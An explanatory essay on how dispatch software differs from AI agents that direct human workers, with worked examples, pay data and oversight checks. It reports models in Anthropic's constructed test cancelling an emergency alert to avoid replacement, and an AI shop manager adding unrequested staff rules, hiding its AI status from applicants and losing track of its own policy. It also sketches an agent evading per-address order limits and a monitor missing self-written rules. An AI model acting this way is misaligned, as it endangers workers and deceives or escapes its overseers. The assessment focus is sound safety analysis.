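# How corporate dispatch software differs from an autonomous AI agent giving orders

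## Dispatch software, AI agents and the safeguards in question

Companies use dispatch software to assign tasks to workers and send them orders, usually through an app. Ride-hailing firms use it to match drivers with passengers, delivery firms use it to send couriers to restaurants and shops, and freight firms use it to find trucks for loads. In Chicago Booth's *How Does Work Change When Your Supervisor Is an App?*, John Paul Rollert calls the wider practice "algorithmic management", a term he takes from Alex Rosenblat, who wrote a book about Uber drivers. It means supervision that machines carry out almost entirely.

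Since about 2015, writers have also cited dispatch software in a debate about whether an AI program with no body could act in the physical world. Dispatch software seems to show that it could, because people already drive and carry things where a program sends them. Critics of the comparison reply that corporate dispatch has safeguards that an AI system giving orders might lack. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how an order reaches a worker.

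### The path of one delivery

According to DoorDash, an American delivery company, a delivery starts when a customer picks a meal in the app and pays. Through a service named Drive, a business can also have its own software request couriers without anyone typing in the request.

The request then enters DeepRed, the company's dispatch engine. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash’s Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes the process. DeepRed first draws up possible offers by looking for nearby couriers who are free or about to finish a job, and for other requests at the same shop or on the same block that one person could carry on the same trip. Statistical models estimate when the food will be ready, how long each leg will take (including parking) and how likely each courier is to accept. An optimisation program then scores the offers, combines deliveries where that saves time,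 and either sends an offer at once or holds it in case a better-placed courier comes free.

Weinstein describes no step where an employee approves an individual offer. Engineers influence offers earlier, by writing the scoring formula, testing changes in simulation and running live experiments on a weekly cycle. In an architecture that DoorDash later set out to replace, users also wrote preferences into configuration files, which DeepRed applied as constraints when it assigned deliveries.

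Next the offer appears on a courier's phone. According to a DoorDash disclosure hosted by Colorado's labour department, the courier sees the services involved, the pick-up and drop-off locations, the estimated time and the minimum pay. DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works* adds that the final amount may be higher than the one shown. Not every app shows this much. When Rollert wrote, around 2019, Uber's American ride-hailing app hid the destination until the driver had arrived to pick up the passenger.

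The courier now accepts or declines the offer. Feng, Liao and Xie (2026), in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, concede in a footnote that "assignment" is a misnomer because couriers are free to turn down any offer. If one declines, DeepRed finds another courier. Uber's delivery service also requires the courier to accept. According to its documentation for businesses, a delivery is "pending" while Uber's software looks for a courier and moves to "pickup" only after a courier has accepted manually in the app. Nobody at the company has to look at the delivery between the customer's order and the courier's acceptance.

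Under DoorDash's terms, a courier who accepts a job agrees to complete it, and a courier whose rating falls below the company's threshold may lose access to certain work or lose the account. After accepting, the courier does the physical work while the app logs it. DoorDash's *Webhooks for deliveries* lists automatic messages sent when the courier accepts the job, confirms arrival at the store and collects the goods.

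The courier may have to prove the delivery at the customer's door. The app prompts for a photograph if the request specifies a contactless drop-off, according to DoorDash's *Drive API (2.1.2)*. DoorDash's *Drive API (0.3.2)* describes another option, checking a PIN code.

DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays* gives two methods for calculating a courier's base pay. Couriers who choose to earn per offer get an amount based on the estimated time, distance and "desirability" of the job, while those who choose to earn by time get a guaranteed hourly rate for the minutes they spend on the delivery. Software can apply either rule without a manager. If the customer leaves a tip, it is probably the only part of the pay that a person sets for that particular delivery.

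### The scale of app-directed work

Uber (2026) reported 4.1 billion trips for the third quarter of 2026, roughly 44 million a day, up 16% from a year earlier. DoorDash handled 993 million orders in its third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *DASH Stock Rockets After DoorDash Announces $17B Instacart Acquisition, Reports Upbeat Q3*. Orders rose 28%, or 17% without Deliveroo, a delivery company DoorDash had bought. Freight makes up about 3% of Uber's bookings.

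A few of Uber's trips have no human driver. The company expected to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its network by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027. These would still handle very little of its total traffic.

Counts of workers are less reliable than counts of trips. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an estimate of 43 million gig workers in the European Union. The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation* repeats a 2023 World Bank estimate of up to 435 million online gig workers worldwide. Neither figure counts drivers and couriers specifically, because gig work also includes computer-based jobs such as translation. It is safe to say that apps dispatch millions of people, since Uber alone had nearly 4 million drivers at the end of 2018.

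### The argument from dispatch

The argument is that dispatch software already gets things moved without having hands, so a more capable program could get other things moved in the same way. For example, a courier carries a bag of food across a city because an offer with a price appeared on a phone. A program wrote the offer, chose the courier and set the pay, and no employee approved it.

Peter Reinhardt, of the software company Segment, published an early and widely read version of this idea in a February 2015 blog post titled *Replacing Middle Management with APIs*. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program calls on another. Reinhardt noticed that startups were putting a layer of software between themselves and their workers. He represented Uber's layer as one imaginary line of code, `uber.drive(card, pointA, pointB)`, which takes a payment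 card, a starting point and a destination and sends a human driver to make the trip. Such lines, he wrote, "directly control real humans". He then imagined programs that combined several of these services, such as one that might buy houses through the property site Redfin and email an assistant instructions for managing the renovation. He added that an AI could affect the real world in the same way, and he thought it was a good time to invest in AI safety.

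That remark takes up two sentences of a post that is mostly about careers, and his readers focused on careers. A reply in Forbes, quoted in BMann Consulting's *Google Cabs And Uber Bots Will Challenge Jobs 'Below The API'*, traced the trend to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that had introduced automated task management in 2005. The reply divided workers into those "above the API", who make the software, and those "below the API", who complete the tasks, and warned that robots might take many of the jobs below the API as soon as 2020. In April Reuven Gorsht wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Could machines replace middle management?* that a machine dispatches the driver, sets his route, pays him and apparently can fire him. *Jobs below the API* (2015), a blog post from May, predicted that software would replace middle managers first and the workers beneath them soon after.

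Robots are behind schedule, and drivers and couriers still do nearly all the carrying. The human route that Reinhardt described in passing is therefore still open, and some AI systems have begun to use it by hiring people for errands through marketplaces set up for the purpose. AI safety activists have long warned, in Semafor's summary, that a system without a body could still threaten humanity by paying people to work for it.

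The comparison shows that very large numbers of people will act on orders that a program chose, often knowing little about the job beyond an address and a price. Software therefore can't be assumed harmless just because it can't act physically itself.

Uber's 4.1 billion trips do not establish that people would take orders from a system that nobody supervises. Uber's engineers, support staff and lawyers were behind every trip, so nobody can work out from the total how much the company mattered. Couriers may accept jobs mainly because a known firm has paid them on time for two years, in which case an unknown sender would struggle to get anything carried. Or they may look mainly at the price and the distance, in which case an unknown sender with money would have little trouble. The trip counts are consistent with both explanations. Sceptics cannot rely on them either, since the presence of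 safeguards at Uber does not show that the safeguards keep dispatch mostly harmless.

### Five safeguards

Those who reject the comparison point to four differences. Engineers choose what the system optimises, which at DoorDash is total delivery time within a budget, as Feng and colleagues report. The system can give only a narrow range of orders, mostly to fetch something from one address and leave it at another. An operations team monitors the system and can override or stop it. The company is also legally responsible for what its system does, under rules such as the EU's Platform Work Directive, which bans firing by algorithm.

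A fifth safeguard is the worker's power to refuse. Reinhardt overlooks it in using the word "control", although DoorDash has to estimate each courier's chance of accepting because couriers do say no. It is unclear how strong this safeguard is. Some gig workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other pressures from the app pushed them to accept unsafe jobs, and Rollert observed that drivers who live on what the app pays can hardly choose to stay at home.

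The objective and the set of orders it can give are built into the software, so a company that replaces the program may lose these safeguards without noticing. The operations team, the law and the worker's ability to refuse are outside the software and remain when it changes, though they may stop working if orders start to arrive another way.

### AI agents and the three arrangements

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, phone, payments or other software. DeepRed is not an agent. It ranks possible offers, sends the best one and, if the courier declines, looks for another courier. An agent whose goal is to get the parcel delivered might respond to a refusal by trying something else, such as writing to the shop, raising the price or phoning someone.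 Its options depend on the tools it has, and where it is deployed determines how many of the company's systems and procedures still apply. Most of the debate concerns three arrangements.

An agent inside the dispatch system chooses the orders, but they still pass through the company's order form, checks and logs. If DoorDash replaced DeepRed's optimisation program with an agent, the courier would see the same screen, with the same addresses and minimum pay, and could not tell that anything had changed.

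An agent with open channels also works for a company, but it can phone, write to, hire and pay people directly. If three couriers turn down a delivery across a flooded district, the agent might phone a fourth and offer extra money, with no order form limiting what it says. In a mild real case mentioned by Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

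An impersonator is a human fraudster or AI agent without authority whose orders appear to come from a legitimate dispatcher or customer. A courier who gets a call from "support" with a new drop-off address may not be able to tell whether the call is genuine or, if it isn't, whether a person or an AI agent is making it, and the company may not know that the order exists.

A safeguard works only in arrangements that preserve the conditions it depends on. The PIN check at the customer's door, for example, depends on the courier using the app and the right person holding the code. An agent inside the dispatch system leaves both conditions in place, so the check still works. When an agent with open channels hires somebody by phone, the job never enters the app, and nobody asks for a code unless the agent arranges it. An impersonator who placed the request under a false name would probably hold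 the code, in which case the check would succeed and the parcel would still go to the wrong person.

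## Checking who sets the objective

People who reject the comparison often start by arguing that engineers choose the objective, the quantity a dispatch system minimises or maximises, so the software can only optimise for what the company asked for. A case small enough to solve by hand shows how much depends on that choice.

### Assignment as arithmetic

Suppose two drivers, A and B, are free and two riders, 1 and 2, are waiting. The pickup times are as follows.

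| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

A program that always matches the nearest pair first will send A to rider 1, because two minutes is the shortest time in the table. That leaves B with a nine-minute drive to rider 2, for a total of 11 minutes. A program that assigns both riders together sends A to rider 2 and B to rider 1, for a total of 7 minutes. Rider 1 waits two minutes longer than under the first program, and rider 2 waits six minutes less.

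Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let c(i, j) be the cost of sending driver i to rider j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the program makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the matches that

minimise Σ c(i, j) × x(i, j)

on condition that every rider gets one driver and no driver gets more than one rider. Without the first half of that condition, the cheapest plan would be to send nobody.

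*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers with riders. Every few seconds, the software gathers the waiting requests and free drivers and matches them as a batch. Each possible match has a weight expressing how good it is, and the software chooses the set of matches with the highest total weight, using each driver and rider at most once. In the paper's two-driver example, matching jointly cuts the total pickup time from 12 minutes to 8.

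The cost of a match can include more than travel time. Suppose engineers add a six-minute penalty to the match between B and rider 1, perhaps because B would have to use a road with a bad accident record. That match now has a cost of 10, which brings the joint plan to 13, so the program returns to the plan with a total of 11. Both drivers get different orders, although no car or rider has moved. Whoever sets the costs decides who goes where, and neither driver could tell from the offer on the phone that a penalty was involved.

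Engineers can also remove a match from consideration, which Lyft calls filtering. Azagirre and colleagues say that most improvements to Lyft's matching over the years came from carefully choosing weights and filters. The choice between a penalty and a filter matters for safety, because a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. If B were 12 minutes from rider 2 instead of 9, the plan that avoids the dangerous road would total 14, and the program would send B down that road unless a filter ruled it out.

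### Costs that the software learns

Engineers at large companies no longer enter every cost by hand. Since 2021, Lyft's software has estimated how much an available driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am and earn $300 and $150 before logging off. The value of being available in Oakland at 7 am is then the average, $225.

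The software uses these values to judge a trip by where it leaves the driver as well as by its fare. The formula is

advantage = r + (1 − p) × (γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare and p is the chance that the trip is cancelled. V(s) is the value of the driver's current position, and V(s′) is the value of the destination. d is the trip's duration, and γ is a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less.

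For the Oakland driver, ignoring cancellations and discounting, a $20 trip to a suburb worth $190 has an advantage of 20 + 190 − 225, or minus $15. A $12 trip to a downtown area worth $240 has an advantage of $27. The software therefore gives the cheaper trip the higher weight, without anyone at Lyft having to decide that this suburb is a bad place to send a driver.

After each match, the software compares its old estimate with the fare plus the value of the destination, and moves the estimate a little towards that sum. If a driver sits idle, it lowers the estimate. In Miami, the values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when there were many riders and few drivers, and returned to similar levels some days later. An earlier system at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, learned from stored records of past trips and might run for a week before its estimates changed.

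*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes a related system that went into full service in a major international market. People designed its scoring function, but the software adjusts the weight of each component as it runs. Learned estimates are still in use, for example in the DoorDash system that Feng and colleagues described in 2026.

The word "fixed" is only partly accurate. Lyft's engineers fixed the criterion, drivers' long-term earnings, and let the software determine which matches serve it. They did not foresee all the results. An early version made poor matches in what Azagirre and colleagues call "a nontrivial number of cases" because it left out some complications of the market. The engineers also decided against deep learning for the value estimates because they considered it not transparent enough for such a critical component.

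Before the launch, Lyft spent a month switching the new method on and off across all its regions. Requests that found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. These are Lyft's figures for its own product, and most of the paper's authors work or worked there. Still, the test shows one way to control a learning system. Staff compared its behaviour with a known alternative before running it everywhere, and they could switch it off within the hour. The software could revise its estimate of Oakland, but it could not replace earnings with another criterion.

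### An objective that works against drivers

A company can control its objective firmly and still harm the people who take its orders. The best evidence comes from a change in how Uber sets pay in Britain. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", in which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently, according to location, time, the likelihood of cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

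*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the change from outside Uber. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used data protection law to obtain Uber's records on 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

On average Uber still kept 25% of the fare, as the company had said, but its share varied widely. Its median share per driver rose to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger when the fare was higher, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. After the change, the amount Uber kept after paying drivers, before subtracting its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips.

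Drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model that the researchers trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average for every trip. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so pay under the new system followed a pattern, but it was different from the one drivers had spent years learning.

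The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The sample is also small compared with Britain's total of about 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who volunteer their records to a campaigning group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The changes in Uber's share are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because a fixed percentage could not have produced them.

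American data also show a large gap between fares and pay. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool for collecting ride-hailing data from drivers. In one set of trips it reports, customers paid an average of $24.71 and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. Part of the difference went on fees, so not all of it was the company's cut.

Nothing in the British data suggests that Uber had lost control of its software. People at Uber chose to separate drivers' pay from fares, and the company then kept more money per hour of driving. Human control of the objective protects the company from surprises, but it protects drivers only as far as the company's aims include them. A comparison with an AI agent therefore shouldn't assume that the present system is safe for drivers. Its advantage is that it has a formula that an identifiable group of people can change.

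### A goal given in words

An AI agent usually receives its goal as a sentence. In the two-driver example, a manager might tell it to pick both riders up quickly and to be careful about the road with the accidents. That instruction doesn't include the six-minute penalty, so the language model has to decide how many minutes of waiting a safer road is worth, and it may decide differently next time.

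The most detailed real case so far is Andon Market, a shop that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna a company credit card and internet access. According to SFist (2026), Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit.

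Luna, an agent with open channels, runs the shop by email and telephone, watches through security cameras and pays with the card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers, but Pirate Wires (2026), whose reporter visited in August, reports three. Andon Labs is their legal employer.

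*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, states that Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff rota without prior human approval. Luna referred problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board".

Luna did badly at the one thing it had been told to do. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale. Two doctors who tried to buy mugs in June spent about two weeks emailing with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

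Luna's handling of staff reveals more about the objective. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually people at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. A member of staff then told Luna that the worker had already received warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

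Accounts disagree about those warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. In LobsterBlog's summary of the lab's findings, *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), Luna and Mona, an agent running a café in Stockholm, forgave 27 late arrivals without any warning. LobsterBlog is written in the voice of an AI agent and is a weak source, but its version fits the lost policy better. The Next Web may have taken the warnings from what the lab's employee told Luna. In both accounts, Luna did not apply its own policy until somebody pointed to it.

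Andon Labs has been fairly open about this. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the lab's 14 August post, which calls the dismissal a first "to our knowledge" but also "a single event". Pirate Wires quotes the lab's remark that Luna "needed a nudge". In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, local reporter Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. The lab gains from the attention, and because its business is finding out where agents fail, even an embarrassing result is useful to it. That is a reason to doubt the headline that an AI fired someone, but there is less reason to doubt the less dramatic finding that Luna lost its own rules.

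### Where the leniency came from

Although Luna was told only to make money, it was a lenient manager, sometimes at the expense of sales. LobsterBlog reports that Luna and Mona approved every request for time off, including seven made with less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. Luna also let an employee work every day in May, which according to the blog broke Californian labour law. Its later explanation was "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". A language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause, but this one fits what Luna did.

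Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said the experiment had not shown an AI to be more ruthless than a human boss, and that a human would probably have fired the worker much sooner. A worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

But Andon Labs did not ask for leniency when it told the model to make a profit. The leniency most likely came from the model's training, which Anthropic carried out before Andon Labs wrote its instructions. If so, a different model could treat the same staff differently under the same instruction. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). LobsterBlog reports that, in scenarios where the interests of staff and business conflict, GLM 5.2 favoured the employee 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the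 business 74% of the time. These figures are second-hand and come from invented dilemmas, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how either model would manage a shop.

The shop has already changed models, and by July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. That month an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". The newer model behaved much like the old one in this instance, but a company could not have predicted that from reading the instruction.

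Luna also filled the gaps in its goal with rules and aims of its own. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna added stricter rules on phone use to the staff handbook after it saw a worker using a phone during a slow hour. Luna also didn't mention in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop, explaining that this would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Both decisions make sense as steps towards running a profitable shop, but neither was in the instructions, and the second withheld something that many applicants would have wanted to know.

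Andon Labs had seen a similar drift from the goal in Project Vend, an earlier experiment with Anthropic. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, a newer model and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, but according to The Next Web, Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Customers who can talk an agent out of its prices have some influence over its objective, whereas a courier can't argue with DeepRed about the value of a minute.

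### The emergency-alert experiment

Anthropic tested a far more serious conflict between a goal and a person's safety in *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Its researchers gave language models control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room with too little oxygen to survive. This set off an automatic emergency alert, which the model could cancel, and some models did. The test comes close to a dispatch decision because the model chose whether help would be sent.

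The design was highly contrived. The researchers arranged for one person to threaten the model's future, gave the model control over that person's rescue, and left no colleague nearby to ask. Real emergency systems should not depend on an email assistant. A model might also treat such a theatrical story as fiction, in which case its choice would reveal little about its conduct at work. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The same text claims that the harmful choices came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and that models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to do harm when they met obstacles to their goals.

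These objections are strong reasons not to use the experiment to estimate how often a dispatching agent would abandon somebody. They are weaker against the narrower conclusion that a language model can bring in considerations nobody listed, which the experiment shows can outweigh a person's life in at least some constructed cases. A dispatch formula cannot trade a rescue against its own replacement, because the formula does not include replacement.

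A later test produced a more sympathetic case of disobedience. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) reported in July that Claude had overruled a fictional chief executive in Anthropic's simulations and helped an employee report a safety concern. The Bureau noted that researchers deliberately construct such scenarios, which raises questions about what they prove and about Anthropic's incentives. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

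The boss's instruction did not determine what Claude did. That is awkward for anyone who has to establish who sets the objective, even if they think, as many readers will, that Claude did the right thing. A dispatch agent that acted this way might refuse to send couriers into a storm when the manager wants deliveries to continue. It might equally stop deliveries that were perfectly safe. The company would have less control in both cases, but couriers would be better off only in the first.

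### What an assessor should look for

An assessor should first find out who can edit the objective. For ordinary dispatch software, that means the people with permission to change the costs, weights and filters. When a company puts an agent inside the dispatch system, the assessor should check whether the agent can change the costs or only choose matches under them. If an agent that can change the costs has the goal of shortening pickups, it could delete the six-minute penalty in the two-driver example, and total pickup time would fall from 11 minutes to 7. The company's reports would show an improvement, but driver B would be on the road the penalty had kept drivers off.

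More people can affect the objective of an agent that has open channels. The company writes the instruction, but the model's developer shapes how the agent interprets it, and workers and customers can shift it in conversation. At Andon Market, one employee's messages helped to turn a recommended warning into a dismissal. An assessor could test this by sending the agent a series of plausible requests from staff and customers and seeing which priorities it gives up. Checking who sets the objective does not catch an impersonator, because the company's objective does not govern orders that the company never issued.

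The next step is to examine the log of changes. Uber presumably knows when it altered its pricing in each region, but outsiders have had trouble finding out. Binns and colleagues had to date the British rollout partly from drivers' testimony. They also lost a year of data on Uber's share because, from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it. An outside assessor therefore needs the log itself, with dates and names.

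The log for an agent has to cover more than a formula, including each version of the instructions, any handbook or memory the agent consults, and the model in use. If Andon Labs had logged only the instruction to make a profit, the log could have shown no change when Claude Fable 5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6. A sensible company would treat a new model as a change of objective and repeat its tests before letting the model manage anyone.

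Finally, an assessor should check whether the agent writes its own sub-goals and whether a person approves them before they affect workers. There may be several layers of sub-goals. Fortune reports that each Andon Labs operation has a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer communications and logistics, so one program may be setting goals for others.

Monitoring the original instruction will not necessarily catch a problem lower down. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs has software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when it breaks a rule. But Luna wrote the attendance policy itself, so the policy may never have been among the rules the software checked. Luna also could not refer the problem to "the Board" while it had lost track of the rule. A simple test is to take a rule the agent wrote in its first week and see whether last week's decisions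 followed it. At Andon Market, that would have revealed the forgotten policy long before the seventeenth late shift.

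## Checking what orders the system can give

A dispatch program can do harm only through the orders it can send. This gives people who reject the comparison a second argument, which does not depend on the objective. Even if an AI agent came to pursue something the company never wanted, it could choose only from the system's order vocabulary, meaning the task types it can assign and the fields it can fill in. In delivery this vocabulary is small, and outsiders can inspect much of it because companies publish their order forms for developers.

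### A delivery order written out

A typical order comes down to six fields.

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Standard delivery | The business, from a fixed list |
| Pickup | A deli at 12 Market Street | The business |
| Drop-off | Flat 3, 40 Elm Road | The business |
| Deadline | 6.30 pm | The business |
| Worker | Courier 5127 | The dispatch software |
| Pay | $7.50 | The dispatch software, plus any tip |

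DoorDash's form for businesses using its Drive service follows the same plan but has many more fields. The business picks one of seven task types, including a standard delivery, a parcel, a large order and several kinds of shopping trip. If a delivery fails, the courier can either return the goods or dispose of them. The business cannot name a courier. The courier's name and vehicle appear only in the software's reply, so somebody with a grudge against a particular courier could not use the form to send that person anywhere.

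Fleet software can
 have an even narrower range of orders. Google's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers of delivery apps, lists four task types: a pickup, a delivery, a scheduled stop (at a depot, for instance) and a period when the vehicle is unavailable because the driver is on a break or refuelling. Nobody can change a task's type after creating it, though companies can attach their own attributes.

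None of these task types is a threat, a demand for secrecy, or an order to follow someone home. If an agent made up a new type, the software should reject the order because that type is not on the list.

The boxes for written instructions are an exception. According to DoorDash's *Ensure accurate pickup & dropoff*, the pickup box is for concise directions to the exact spot where the courier should collect the order. One sample instruction in the Drive documentation directs the courier to the bar, and another gives a gate code. An instruction to keep quiet about the job could go in the same place. The documentation lists a pattern for the drop-off box that would allow only 3 to 64 letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, but the pattern is probably a mistake because the documentation's own example contains spaces. An assessor would have to send test orders to find out what the software accepts.

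Dispatch software cannot send a threat through its fixed fields, but it may be able to send one through its text boxes. A company could remove most of that risk by replacing the boxes with a menu of stock phrases, though couriers would then lose specific directions, such as how to find an unmarked side door.

### What the form leaves open

The form accepts almost any address in the area the company serves. Wolt, a delivery company that DoorDash owns, gives an example in its documentation where the software refuses an order because the drop-off is 10,711 metres from the pickup and the limit is 8,000. According to Wolt's list of error codes, the software also refuses an order if the shop is closed or if the business has already used the same reference number. These checks establish whether a courier can make the delivery, but not whether anyone at the address wants it. A business that sends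 the same order twice under different reference numbers would also get past the duplicate check.

A check can also cover the wrong field. A DoorDash feature that is not yet generally available lets a business supply exact coordinates along with the address. The courier's app then navigates by the coordinates, while the software uses the address to set the fee and decide whether DoorDash serves the location. Unless another check compares the two, the software could approve one place and send the courier to another.

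The software relies on the sender to report what is in a delivery. The business lists the items and answers yes-or-no questions about whether they include alcohol, tobacco, hemp or several kinds of medicine. A courier who collects a sealed bag usually can't check the answers.

Each form also describes a single order, with no field for how many other orders the same sender placed that morning or where those are going.

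### Harm by combination

Suppose an AI agent running a promotion for a drinks company needs to get free samples to several streets by lunchtime. The delivery company has had trouble with pranks, so its software allows at most 5 orders per address in ten minutes. The agent places 5 orders to each of 60 neighbouring addresses. No address exceeds the limit, so the software accepts all 300 orders.

Now suppose that the only road to those addresses also leads to a hospital's ambulance entrance. Hundreds of cars and mopeds would block it. But each order has a real address, legal contents and reasonable pay, and doesn't show how many others there are, so an employee who read any one of them would approve it.

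If the limit is k orders per address and the sender can choose n addresses, the software allows k × n orders. With 60 addresses, lowering k to 1 still lets 60 vehicles through, and the sender can make up the difference by adding addresses. The number of free couriers also limits how many can set out at once. If the district has 90, sending them all would leave nobody to make other deliveries there.

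A limit on drop-offs per area works better. If the software allowed 40 drop-offs within 500 metres in any ten minutes, the last of the 300 orders would go out 70 minutes after the first, and somebody might notice the queue on the road before then. The same limit would delay lunch deliveries in a busy office district, so the company would need higher limits in such places. It would also have to count orders from all accounts together, because an agent with three accounts could otherwise send 120 couriers in ten minutes.

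A narrow vocabulary restricts the form of each order but does much less to restrict the combined effect of several hundred acceptable orders. The agent in this example means no harm, but hackers sent a crowd of taxis to one Moscow avenue in 2022, which suggests that a malicious person could use the same gap.

### A new task type: closing a car door

Companies can also add new orders to a system's vocabulary. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, cannot drive away if a passenger leaves a door open. In early 2026 a DoorDash courier in Atlanta posted a screenshot of a job offer to go and close one. Gioino (2026) reports in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* that the job paid $6.25 plus $5 on completion. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* adds that the extra $5 depended on proof that the courier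 had done the job.

Waymo and DoorDash confirmed the pilot in a joint statement to 404 Media, reported in *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. According to the statement, "nearby Dashers are notified" when a door is ajar. There is no mention of an employee approving each request, though there may be one.

Waymo had already used Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers, for the same purpose in Los Angeles, where drivers reported earning up to $24 a door. The DoorDash job had no parcel or recipient, but it could reach a courier through the same app, with a place and a price, like a food order. Waymo and DoorDash had agreed to add this type of task, and couriers learned of it when the offer appeared.

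This is a fairly reassuring way for the range of possible orders to grow. People at both companies made the decision and could presumably say when, and a courier can see that closing a car door is harmless. But if an assessor had examined the order form in 2025 and found only deliveries, that finding would have been out of date within months.

The doors were also part of a larger service called Tasks, which DoorDash (2026) announced in March 2026. Businesses use it to pay couriers for short jobs such as photographing a hotel entrance or helping a stranded driverless car. DoorDash said more than 2 million tasks had been completed since 2024 and that it planned to add more types. Claims Journal's *DoorDash’s New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (2026) reported that the service left out California, New York City, Seattle and Colorado, where regulation is tight.

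DoorDash now markets this service to people who build AI agents. *Put 8 million Dashers to work for your business* describes an agent that handles a user's request, finds the address, selects an item and engages a courier, with "No human in the loop". DoorDash is advertising what was an imaginary line of code in Reinhardt's 2015 post. The advertisement doesn't show that any agent has used the service, and a business that wants an unlisted kind of job still has to write to DoorDash and describe it. That conversation may be the most important check in the arrangement, because it lets a person turn down a type of task before any courier sees it.

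### Tasks in free text

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, lets requesters describe a task in ordinary language and name a price instead of choosing from a short list of jobs. Agents can do this through an API. In practice, the limits on what they can request are the site's moderation and what people will agree to do.

The site's sign-up figures are much larger than its record of work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the site's 303 public tasks on 20 February, when it claimed 539,000 registered workers. The site listed 37 as completed, but its data showed that no worker had filled a place on 35 of those, so the requesters may simply have closed them. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

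People willing to do the work were evidently easier to find than requesters who would hire them. The preprint gives two incompatible totals for applications, about 51,000 in one passage and about 30,000 in another, but even the lower figure is nearly 100 per task.

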